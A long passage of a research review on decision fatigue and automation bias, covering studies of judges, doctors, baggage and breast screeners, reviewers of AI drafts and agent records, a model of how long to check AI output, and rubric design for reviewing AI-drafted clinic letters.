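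New data from the same parole system show a weaker version of the pattern. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings and found that approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% during a session. The fall remained when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. But two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, and the two papers disagree about how cases were ordered. According to the original, the order depended on when lawyers arrived, while officials cited in the new paper said that the prison service set it at random.

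Neither study measured accuracy, because nobody knows which prisoners should have had parole. A judge who refuses more requests late in a session may be making worse decisions or merely stricter ones.

Health care studies are much larger but often have the same problem with the order of cases. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian GPs. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more of the drugs that patients ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that need explaining. For every 15 patients a doctor had already seen that day, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7%, while the odds fell by 21.9% for statins and 25.0% for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescriptions did not change, and sedative prescriptions, which they had expected to rise, fell slightly.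 The analysis adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex, but not for why they had come, so antibiotic prescriptions may have risen simply because people with sudden infections get the last appointments of the day.

The antibiotic result did not recur among Israeli military doctors. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers about two million consultations with 317 doctors. The share of consultations that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4% in the first hour of the day to 8.0% in the last, and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, and neither did spinal X-rays for back pain. The researchers read the changes in sick leave and referrals as signs of fatigue, but their only measure of fatigue was the time of day. Soldiers who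 feel too ill to work may well see a doctor first thing in the morning, which could also explain the fall in sick leave.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. The journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data, which left them little room to search for a pattern afterwards. The full data set covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

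For a few hours each afternoon, nurses nearing the end of a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the second for 0.6. The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, as the safe choice, and to give their own usual rating for that type of complaint more often. In 9,648 such calls, the two groups barely differed on either measure. Nurses were also no more cautious or predictable just before a break than just after it. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

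Nurses on the helpline gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about 8 am and 19.3% at about 6 pm. This rise alone doesn't show that tired nurses become more cautious, because the callers probably also change over the day, as the mix of AI drafts in a queue can.

The Swedish study is the most convincing test of decision fatigue described here, but it also had no correct answers to compare the ratings with. A nurse could give the same average rating all day while putting more callers in the wrong category. Financial forecasts are easier to check because companies later report their earnings. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 papers, one of which used 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. But those may also be days of unusual news, when earnings are harder to predict.

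### Task load, expertise and control over the pace

The screening studies had checkable answers, so they offer the best test of why accuracy falls in some places and not in others.

| Setting | Pace | Targets found as the session went on | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, low or average load | Several bags a minute | No clear change | Slightly fewer |
| Baggage, high load | More bags a minute | Fewer | Fewer |
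| Breast screening, England | About one woman a minute | No clear change over 200 cases | About 30% fewer |
| Breast screening, Norway | Faster than in England | 5% fewer over 100 cases | 19% fewer false alarms |

Task load is the explanation that best fits the results in this table. In both airport studies, screeners' hit rate fell under high load and held steady under low load. The English breast-screening readers, who worked at the slowest pace, showed no clear decline. The airport results also count against monotony as the main cause, because bored screeners should have done worst when they had few bags to check.

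There is no single safe pace. Meuter and Lacherez found a decline above 5.4 images a minute, but screeners in the longer sessions that Buser and colleagues studied showed no clear decline at an average of about seven, based on the paper's totals. The number of images per minute also doesn't measure how hard each image is to judge. Clinicians who edit draft notes review far fewer items a minute than airport screeners, but each note contains many statements to check. Paid raters who score short chatbot answers against an hourly target work at a pace closer to that of busy screeners.

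Neither airport study changed the load deliberately, so the link could have another cause. Bags may be harder to search at busy times, although Buser's team adjusted for the time of day. Screeners who rush judge more images per minute, so a high measured load may partly result from careless work.

Expertise could partly explain why the English breast readers did so well. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that an expert can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image is abnormal. A reader with that skill might spend a quarter less time on each case and lose very little accuracy. But expertise can't be enough on its own, because the baggage screeners were also professionals, averaging about three years in the job, and the Norwegian readers were radiologists. None of these studies compared novices with experts on the same task.

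Taylor-Phillips and colleagues put more weight on breast readers' control over their work, which includes deciding how long to look at each image and when to take a break. They recommend letting readers continue for several sessions of up to 200 cases if they wish, but their data support this only for people who choose to continue. Readers who felt tired could stop, so the study can't show what would happen if a manager required everyone to read 200 cases in a row.

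Baggage screeners had some of the same freedom, since those in the longer sessions could stop whenever they liked, but their hit rate still fell when they were busy. They had less control over the time they spent on each bag, because they had a 20-second limit and passengers were waiting. The effect of that control is hard to separate from the effect of task load, because a long queue increases the load and also takes away the control. To separate them, researchers would have to give two groups the same number of items per hour and let only one group decide how to divide the time.

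The parole rulings don't fit any of the three explanations. The judges heard about ten cases an hour, had more than 22 years' experience on average and chose when to take their breaks, so their decisions should have been among the most stable. Instead, they changed more than any others described here. Parole decisions may be unusually sensitive to mood or hunger, but the mismatch is also a reason to suspect that the order of the cases produced part of the effect.

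## What changes when the work being checked comes from an AI system

Baggage screeners and breast-screening radiologists usually form their own opinion of each image, but a reviewer of AI output starts from a finished draft or a suggested answer, often from a system that has been right many times before. Reviewers can then miss errors because they trust the system, as well as because they are tired. For example, they may miss a wrong dose because they have been reading for two hours, or because the last fifty doses were correct and they no longer look closely.

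Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it does not depend on how long a reviewer has been working, so someone who trusts the system too much can approve a faulty draft even at the start of the day. Rest should make a reviewer less tired, but it gives them no reason to trust the AI less. Seeing the AI make an obvious mistake should lower their trust without relieving their fatigue.

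Fatigue and trust are easy to confuse because both can grow during a session, trust as one good draft follows another. Trust can even lower sensitivity (d'). A reviewer who never opens the source spreadsheet has no evidence that 14.2% should have been 12.4%, so they can't tell the right figure from the wrong one, however alert they are. Sensitivity may therefore fall over a session because reviewers have stopped looking things up.

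### Accuracy over a session of judging AI text

Two studies from 2026 tracked people's judgments of AI text over a session, with different results. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, showed people news items written by humans or by one of seven language models. People used sliders to rate whether each item was human or machine writing and whether it was real or fake. Their accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% in responses 1–10 to 60.9% in responses 21–30, while their accuracy at telling machine from human writing stayed at about 56%, not far above guessing.

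The ten-point fall is large enough to matter in any review team, but fatigue may not be the cause. The 504 participants made only 2,438 judgments, under five each on average. If everyone made at least one, no more than 96 people can have reached a 21st, so the late figure comes from a small group who may have differed from the others from the start. Judgments that took more than 34 seconds were right about real and fake news 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. If the people who stayed longest were mostly those who clicked through quickly, accuracy would appear to fall even if nobody tired. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory and leave an analysis that allows for dropout to future work. They also don't give separate hit and false alarm rates for early and late responses, so the cause could be a change in people's criterion.

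*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) found no change in judges' choices over a session. The 251 judges compared pairs of short opinion pieces about remote work and chose the one "written by a human". Both writers in each pair had access to a chatbot, but one had received a warning that detection software would scan the piece. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece 45.87% of the time in the first third of their sessions, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last.

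Tabach divided each judge's own session into thirds, so people who left early distort the comparison much less. But the judges completed only about eight pairs each and were close to guessing throughout. Each third contains about 670 choices, so chance alone could move its figure by nearly four points in either direction. The judges were only about that far from an even split, so they could have lost all their ability without the figures clearly showing it. They also weren't looking for errors. The study is therefore weak evidence that people can check AI drafts for an hour without tiring, just as the first study is weak evidence that they can't.

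*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on much more severe tiredness. It analysed data from 36 sailors and other military staff who stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar scans of the ocean floor for dangerous objects. Each person searched for up to three hours at 7 am, 6 pm, half past midnight and 7 am the next day. In three of the four sessions, software circled likely targets, and the searcher accepted or rejected each circle. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects.

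With the software's help, people's accuracy held steady through the night, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. That could be a problem for a team whose reviewers escalate only the cases they feel unsure about, because tired reviewers may escalate the wrong ones.

The software may have protected people from the effects of sleep loss, but the experiment can't show this. Everyone did their one session without the software in the morning or early evening, when they were still alert, so nobody knows how they would have done without it at 7 am the next day. Practice may also have offset some of the tiredness. Being awake for 24 hours is also different from reviewing for two hours after a normal night's sleep.

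Tired people reported less trust in the software as the night went on, but their ratings may not reflect how often they accept wrong suggestions.

### The effort of checking

Many workers say that AI tires them. A Boston Consulting Group survey of about 1,500 workers, covered in Fortune's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026), popularized the phrase "AI brain fry." Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports that the survey linked some patterns of AI use to mental fatigue and others to less burnout. Workers said the tools were intensifying their work instead of simplifying it, which the article connects to companies that encourage employees to oversee teams of AI agents and reward them for heavy use.

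The survey measures how people feel, but not how many errors they miss. Someone with too much work may use more AI and feel more exhausted, even if AI isn't the cause of the exhaustion. And people who know a survey is about AI may blame AI for tiredness that has other causes.

Checking AI output may be tiring partly because reviewers have to answer for it. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software engineers said this responsibility led them to spend extra effort verifying and justifying the output. One said that AI had not eased their cognitive load, since they now had more to do and still had to read each result line by line.

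Experiments on programming have had mixed results. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand existing code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. The paper attributes the increase to the added work of managing the assistant and comparing its account of the code with their own. It also notes that assistants, unlike difficult programming tools, are designed to feel easy to use. If so, people may underestimate their workload, and a survey would miss some of it.

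Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, had 60 people complete three Python programming tasks with or without AI. In this study, AI lowered the workload, saved time and improved the code. The results may differ from the other study's because an assistant can write much of the code for people but can't understand it for them. Even so, stress and fatigue rose from task to task. Part of that rise was statistically linked to how much checking and repair people did, as estimated from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code and pauses. An AI tool can therefore make a job easier overall while the remaining checking still tires people.

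### Scans that the AI has already cleared

Breast screening in Germany provides evidence on trust. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans. If they used the AI software, it tagged more than half of the examinations as normal before they looked. It also showed an alert, called a safety net, when a radiologist judged an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious.

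Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the software tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it left unclassified and 99 seconds on those in the safety-net group. The software gives the normal tag to the scans that look least suspicious, so the short reading times do not necessarily mean that the tag made radiologists careless. They might have read the same scans just as quickly without it. The study could not test this, because it had no way to time the radiologists who worked without the software.

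Spending less time on scans the software judged normal also makes sense, because radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 of those women, compared with about one in 160 in the study overall. Across the whole programme, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They recalled about the same share of women for further tests in both groups.

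The study contains a better test of automation bias than the reading times. The software also classified the scans that radiologists read without it, but the radiologists couldn't see the results. This allows a comparison between scans it classified as normal where at least one radiologist could see the tag and similar scans where neither could.

| Scans the software judged normal | Tag visible | Tag hidden |
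|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference of radiologists for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 examinations | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists sent the same share of scans for discussion whether or not the tag was visible, which is some evidence that they didn't simply approve whatever the software had cleared. But they found fewer cancers among the scans with a visible tag, which could be because the tag made them less thorough. Neither comparison is conclusive, because there were only 45 cancers and these raw figures don't adjust for differences between the groups. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, and some used it for the normal scans and then switched to their old program for the rest.

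The safety net reduced the scope for automation bias because radiologists had to decide before seeing the alert. They saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to the discovery of 204 cancers. They rejected the rest, so they did not defer to the machine automatically. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, but only later follow-up of the women can show whether they were.

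### When people stop checking

Interviews can suggest why people check less, which reading times can't. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the system had repeatedly done well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some deliberately checked less, while others noticed the lapse only when something went wrong. One of these users started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. One interviewee also associated these lapses with tiredness and slouching.

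The same team then tested 36 programmers on six short tasks each. In each task, a coding agent wrote a Python function, and the programmer had to make sure that it met the requirements. A third of the functions were correct, a third had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a third had a defect that the checks missed. The team told the programmers that passing the checks did not guarantee that a function was correct.

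The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but much of this could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, would not necessarily reveal the error. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero.

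In 35 cases, programmers produced evidence of the defect, but they misread it in five of these, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where the defect remained. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Careful checking probably explains some of that difference, but repairing a defect also takes time.

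Tiredness is unlikely to be the main cause of these misses. Programmers fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and several later said this made them check more carefully. Practice may also have helped.

A visible failure may also have made programmers more suspicious, but only briefly. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one with an obvious fault, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When they completed a correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe it as suggestive.

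The results may not carry over directly to ordinary work. Two thirds of the agent's functions had a fault, so these programmers had far more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do. When errors are rare, the prevalence effect should make people miss a larger share of them. But one participant admitted to checking less because nothing important was at stake, and professional programmers might take more care over code that their customers will use.

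### Long records of an agent's work

Some AI agents operate a web browser and other programs to complete tasks on their own. A reviewer can inspect a record of everything the agent did, but it may be very long. Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, warn that the risk of complacency grows as agents need less human involvement.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed. One user saw that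 the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, people judged answers that an agent had already produced. Those who approved a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the agent's steps may have encouraged this mistake. People judged 39% of wrong answers correctly with the flowchart, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two formats also came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

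For the third study, the researchers built a screen that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. People judged 77.1% of answers correctly with this screen and 72.9% with the original record, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that they approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

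When people caught a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen, down from 271. But when they approved a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The screen may have caused some of this false confidence. It showed a green tick whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong, so reviewers who relied on the ticks were partly relying on the agent to check itself.

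### Why too much trust makes a reviewer faster and worse

Reviewers who check less because the AI is usually right are making a sensible trade-off if they know how often it is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when they don't know this.

In the model, a draft contains at most one defect that matters, and the reviewer spends V minutes looking for it. If the defect is there, the chance of finding it is:

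1 − e^(−V/κ)

Kappa (κ) is the average number of minutes a reviewer takes to find a defect. If κ is 5, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the defect in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The first few minutes are the most productive because the defect is more likely not to have been found yet. These percentages come from a formula in a naval theory of search published in 1946.

How long a reviewer should check depends on what an error costs. Suppose that a defect takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs someone c minutes if it escapes. Each defect found then saves c − R minutes. If the reviewer believes that a share b of drafts is defective, another minute of checking can be expected to save this many minutes:

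b × (c − R) ÷ κ × e^(−V/κ)

Checking is worthwhile until that saving falls to one minute, because any further checking would take longer than it saves. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ × ln(b × (c − R) ÷ κ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an escaped defect counts as a loss of 600 minutes. With these values, checking isn't worth the time if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective.

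Suppose an AI system makes a serious mistake in 10% of its drafts. One reviewer knows this, while another believes the figure is 1%. Both use the formula correctly.

| Average per draft | Reviewer who believes 10% | Reviewer who believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Share of defects found | 92% | 15% |
| Share of all drafts with an escaped defect | 0.85% | 8.5% |
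| Repair time | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Later cost of escaped defects | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |

The second reviewer finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner and would look far more productive on a timesheet. But ten times as many errors get through, which adds about 46 minutes of work per draft later. Overall, too much trust wastes about 33.5 minutes per draft, and much of that time may be someone else's.

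If a reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, the average loss per draft is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes in the same example, so too much suspicion loses much less time than too much trust. These amounts depend on the assumed formula for finding defects, but under any formula, a reviewer who thinks errors are rarer has no reason to check for longer, so they will finish at least as quickly and let at least as many errors through.

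The model also implies that a better AI system may not lead to better finished work. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, a reviewer who knew this would cut their checking time from 12.3 to 8.9 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with a defect would stay at 0.85%. The improvement would save time instead of preventing errors, until the AI became so reliable that checking was no longer worthwhile.

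The model assumes that reviewers never flag a correct item and that they care about the full loss from a missed error, even if another department bears it. Real reviewers may not fit these assumptions. A rater with an hourly target, for example, may have little reason to care about that loss. They would check too little even if they knew the true error rate, and their results would look just like those of someone who trusted the AI too much.

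Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude model checked AI-written briefs, each with nine financial figures from three companies, and could look up the figures in the companies' official filings. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, none of the 40 final briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer lines per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped.

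Whenever the AI reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It missed errors because it didn't look up the relevant lines, which fits the model. In a separate test with several error rates, however, it usually checked either everything or nothing, while the model predicts that the amount of checking changes gradually with the error rate. Its instructions also stated the penalty for a lookup and for a missed error, which people seldom know.

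Lijo also cites an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who worked without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% reached the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some advice on how to use it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. The model predicts this result for people who trust AI too much, but the consultants might also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment has no consequences. Researchers would have to give some consultants the AI's true error rate to tell these explanations apart.

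### How tiredness and trust combine

Lijo's model does not include tiredness, but it is simple to add. A tired reviewer may need longer to find the same defect, which means a higher κ, while trust affects how many minutes the reviewer chooses to spend. Suppose that tiredness doubles κ from 5 to 10 minutes, and that a trusting reviewer believes errors are a third as common as they are. The doubling is assumed for illustration, since no study described here has measured κ in people. The table shows how many defects are missed per 100 defective drafts, with the other figures as before.

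| | Knows the error rate and checks for 12.3 minutes | Trusts the AI too much and checks for 6.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rested (κ = 5) | 8 | 25 |
| Tired (κ = 10) | 29 | 50 |

In this example, a break that fully restored the tired and trusting reviewer would reduce the number of missed defects from 50 to 25. Telling the reviewer the true error rate, without a break, would reduce it to 29, and doing both would reduce it to 8. A manager who tried only breaks might conclude that fatigue was a minor problem, when excessive trust was preventing much of the benefit of breaks.

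A tired reviewer who knew they had slowed down could compensate by taking more time. With κ at 10, the best checking time rises from 12.3 minutes to 17.7. The baggage screeners and breast-screening radiologists instead became faster as their sessions went on. If reviewers of AI output do the same, they will spend less time checking when they need more, and they will miss more defects than the table shows.

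## How a rubric-based review screen works

With a rubric, a reviewer checks the same points in every draft, however much they trust the AI. In a clinic letter, for example, they decide whether the doses are right, then whether the diagnoses are right, and so on, instead of judging the whole letter at once. They use a written standard for each answer.

The reviewer also has less to remember. Someone comparing a dose with a prescription doesn't have to keep the follow-up appointment in mind, because the screen still shows that item as unanswered. But a rubric can't make up for missing information, such as a prescription that the reviewer can't open.

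### Scores, scales and order

A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment, while an analytic rubric produces a separate one for each criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that holistic scoring is faster but less informative. For example, a holistic score of three out of five doesn't show whether a letter contains a wrong dose or just clumsy sentences.

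When a reviewer scores several criteria, one strong impression can affect every rating, which is known as a halo effect. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) reports that online workers who rated several criteria at once gave scores that bunched together, and a halo effect is the likely cause. AI drafts may encourage this effect. O'Kane and colleagues warn that these drafts read fluently even when they contain errors serious enough to change a patient's care, so a reviewer who likes the prose might also mark the doses as correct.

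Items about a single checkable fact leave less room for a halo effect. The instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, specify simple statements that are easy to verify as true or false. Yes/no items suit facts such as doses and dates, while graded levels suit qualities that vary by degree, such as clarity, although neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a test where an AI judge was right about factual accuracy 87% of the time but chose the exact level on graded criteria only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. Part of the gap arises because a longer scale offers more ways to be wrong. Human reviewers may differ from an AI judge, but *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports that human scorers of physics exams also became more consistent when they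 moved from holistic scores to a checklist.

The order of the items can also matter. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), moving a criterion to another place in the list changed the average score that one AI judge gave it by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. People may respond to order differently, and for them the main argument for putting serious items first is practical. A reviewer who finds a fatal fault can reject the draft at once, and if their attention fades partway down the list, it is the minor items that get a less careful review. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses a similar order for AI judges, which start with a "gatekeeper" criterion, an objective rule such as a word limit.

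### Evidence and the AI's own answers

A screen can require reviewers to mark the passage that supports each answer. This makes it harder to answer without reading, and lets a colleague check the work later. Reviewers can't mark an omission, such as a missing symptom, in the draft, so they have to find it in the transcript or the patient's record.

Some systems find the evidence for the reviewer. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI applications, highlights passages beside an AI judge's verdicts. *OASIS* (2026), a platform for assessing learners, shows the evidence and reasoning behind each AI score. Reviewers spend less time searching, but those who read only the selected passages may miss another passage that contradicts them.

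The AI's answers can appear before or after the reviewer gives their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both arrangements on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after giving their own.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, those who saw the flag from the start were more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These are small differences between small groups. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not noticeably slow people down. However, those who answered first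 changed only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed, so they made little use of its help.

Filling in the AI's answers in advance may have a stronger effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 online workers who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. Most workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested when they saw no suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw them. All five workers on a quotation chose 8% of the AI's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen had already highlighted them. The suggestions did not save time. The task was subjective, so the shift doesn't prove that the workers became less accurate, but it does show that their agreement was weak evidence of the AI's quality.

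Showing the AI's opinion first is not always harmful. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 doctors, whose diagnostic scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI scored slightly higher on its own than either group did with its help, so following it usually helped. A reviewer's job is to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, which is a reason to hide its answers on serious items until the reviewer has answered.

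### When one serious fault decides the outcome

If the screen adds up the answers, good marks on minor points can outweigh a dangerous error. Aich and colleagues measure this risk with failure score retention, the largest share of the total score that a draft can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If all weights are positive, the formula is:

failure score retention = 1 − (smallest share of the total weight on any essential criterion)

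With six equally weighted items, a letter whose only error is a wrong dose scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%, and would clear a pass mark of 80%. If the designer raises the weight on medicines to 40% and gives the other five items 12% each, that letter scores 60% and fails, but a letter with only a wrong diagnosis scores 88% and passes. Because the weights add up to 100%, raising the weight on one item leaves fewer points to lose on the others.

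Even experts can get the weights wrong. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, Aich and colleagues found that the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. However, they used an AI model to simulate the specialists who judged which criteria were essential, and real specialists might have disagreed.

A minimum score on every criterion prevents high scores on some criteria from making up for a very low score on another. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes passing a manuscript only if it averages at least 3.5 out of 5 and scores at least 2 on each of four criteria. A manuscript with three scores of 5 and one of 1 would fail, even though its average is 4.0.

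But a single mistaken "no" can also stop a sound draft. If any one of five items can block a letter, and a reviewer wrongly fails each item 2% of the time, about 10% of sound letters will be held up, assuming the mistakes are independent.

### A six-item rubric for a clinic letter

Published lists of AI errors are a good starting point for a rubric. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, has seven error categories, including factual errors, omissions, invented content, contradictions and unclear language. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI scribes most often left out patients' symptoms, normal findings and social circumstances. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found 11 cases of invented outpatient follow-up and two of misreported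 examination findings.

The following rubric, made up for illustration, covers many of these faults. The first five items need a yes or no.

| Item | Standard | Where the reviewer looks | Effect on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medicines | Every drug, dose and frequency matches the prescription | Prescription | "No" blocks it |
| 2. Diagnoses | Every diagnosis is in this patient's record or came from this consultation | Record or transcript | "No" blocks it |
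| 3. Findings | Every test result and examination finding matches the record | Record | "No" blocks it |
| 4. Follow-up | The doctor and patient agreed every appointment, test and referral in the letter | Transcript | "No" blocks it |
| 5. Omissions | The letter includes every symptom and worry that the patient raised | Transcript | "No" blocks it |
| 6. Wording | 1 = a patient could misread an instruction; 2 = instructions are clear but some terms need explaining; 3 = clear throughout | Letter | Only a score of 1 blocks it |

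Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes has been taking 500 mg of slow-release metformin once a day without side effects, and her doctor raises the dose to 1,000 mg. The AI draft says the dose has gone up to 2,000 mg because her diabetes control has worsened. Some patients take 2,000 mg, so the figure doesn't look wrong on its own.

The screen opens on the medicines item, with the letter alongside. The reviewer clicks on the dose in the letter, opens the prescription and sees 1,000 mg. They answer "no", which blocks the letter and opens a box for the correction. The AI's own answer appears only after that. If it is "yes", a reviewer who had seen it first might not have opened the prescription.

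After correcting the dose, the reviewer checks that item again and moves on. Diabetes is in the patient's record, the blood pressure reading is correct, and the blood test planned for three months from now is in the transcript. The letter mentions the tiredness she reported, and its instructions are clear. Every item now passes, so the reviewer approves the letter.

The letter still gives a false reason for the change. Her doctor raised the dose because she had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether her diabetes control had worsened. This error is based on one in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, where a clinician spotted it in an AI summary of a simulated patient record. Another doctor who read the letter might conclude that metformin was failing and add a second drug. No item covers the reasons for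 a treatment, and the claim is not a test result, so a reviewer could answer all six items correctly and still miss the error.

The team could add a seventh item about reasons, but the rubric also omits allergies, and adding an item for every gap would soon make the list long. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* describes a 72-item rubric for newborns leaving intensive care. Across 401 babies, only 9% to 11% of the possible comparisons were usable, partly because many items concerned conditions that a particular baby did not have. A reviewer would have to dismiss those items one by one unless the software hid them.

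The reviewer can also read the whole letter first and finish with an open item such as "Is anything else wrong?" This provides a place to record unexpected faults, but finding them depends on the general reading that the rubric was meant to make less necessary.

### Writing and revising the items

Aich and colleagues list nine ways a rubric can fail, including subjective wording, several questions in one item, missing criteria, duplicates and badly chosen weights. To test whether these faults could be detected automatically, they damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. An AI model that read each rubric gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A set of statistical measures identified the type of damage 75% of the time, but only by comparing each damaged rubric with its original, which a team writing its first rubric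 wouldn't have.

Trying out the items on real material is more practical. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) started with a 21-item yes/no checklist for judging how fully researchers report a type of statistical analysis. Five AI models applied it to 38 studies that human experts had already rated. The models nearly always agreed with the experts on some items, but only about 10% of the time on the worst.

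The disagreements exposed unclear wording. One item asked whether a study gave the number of cases in each class "for all models tested". The AI models often answered "yes" after finding the numbers for some of the statistical models, while the experts answered "no" unless the study gave them for all of the models. The team split the item into one about the final model and one about all the models.

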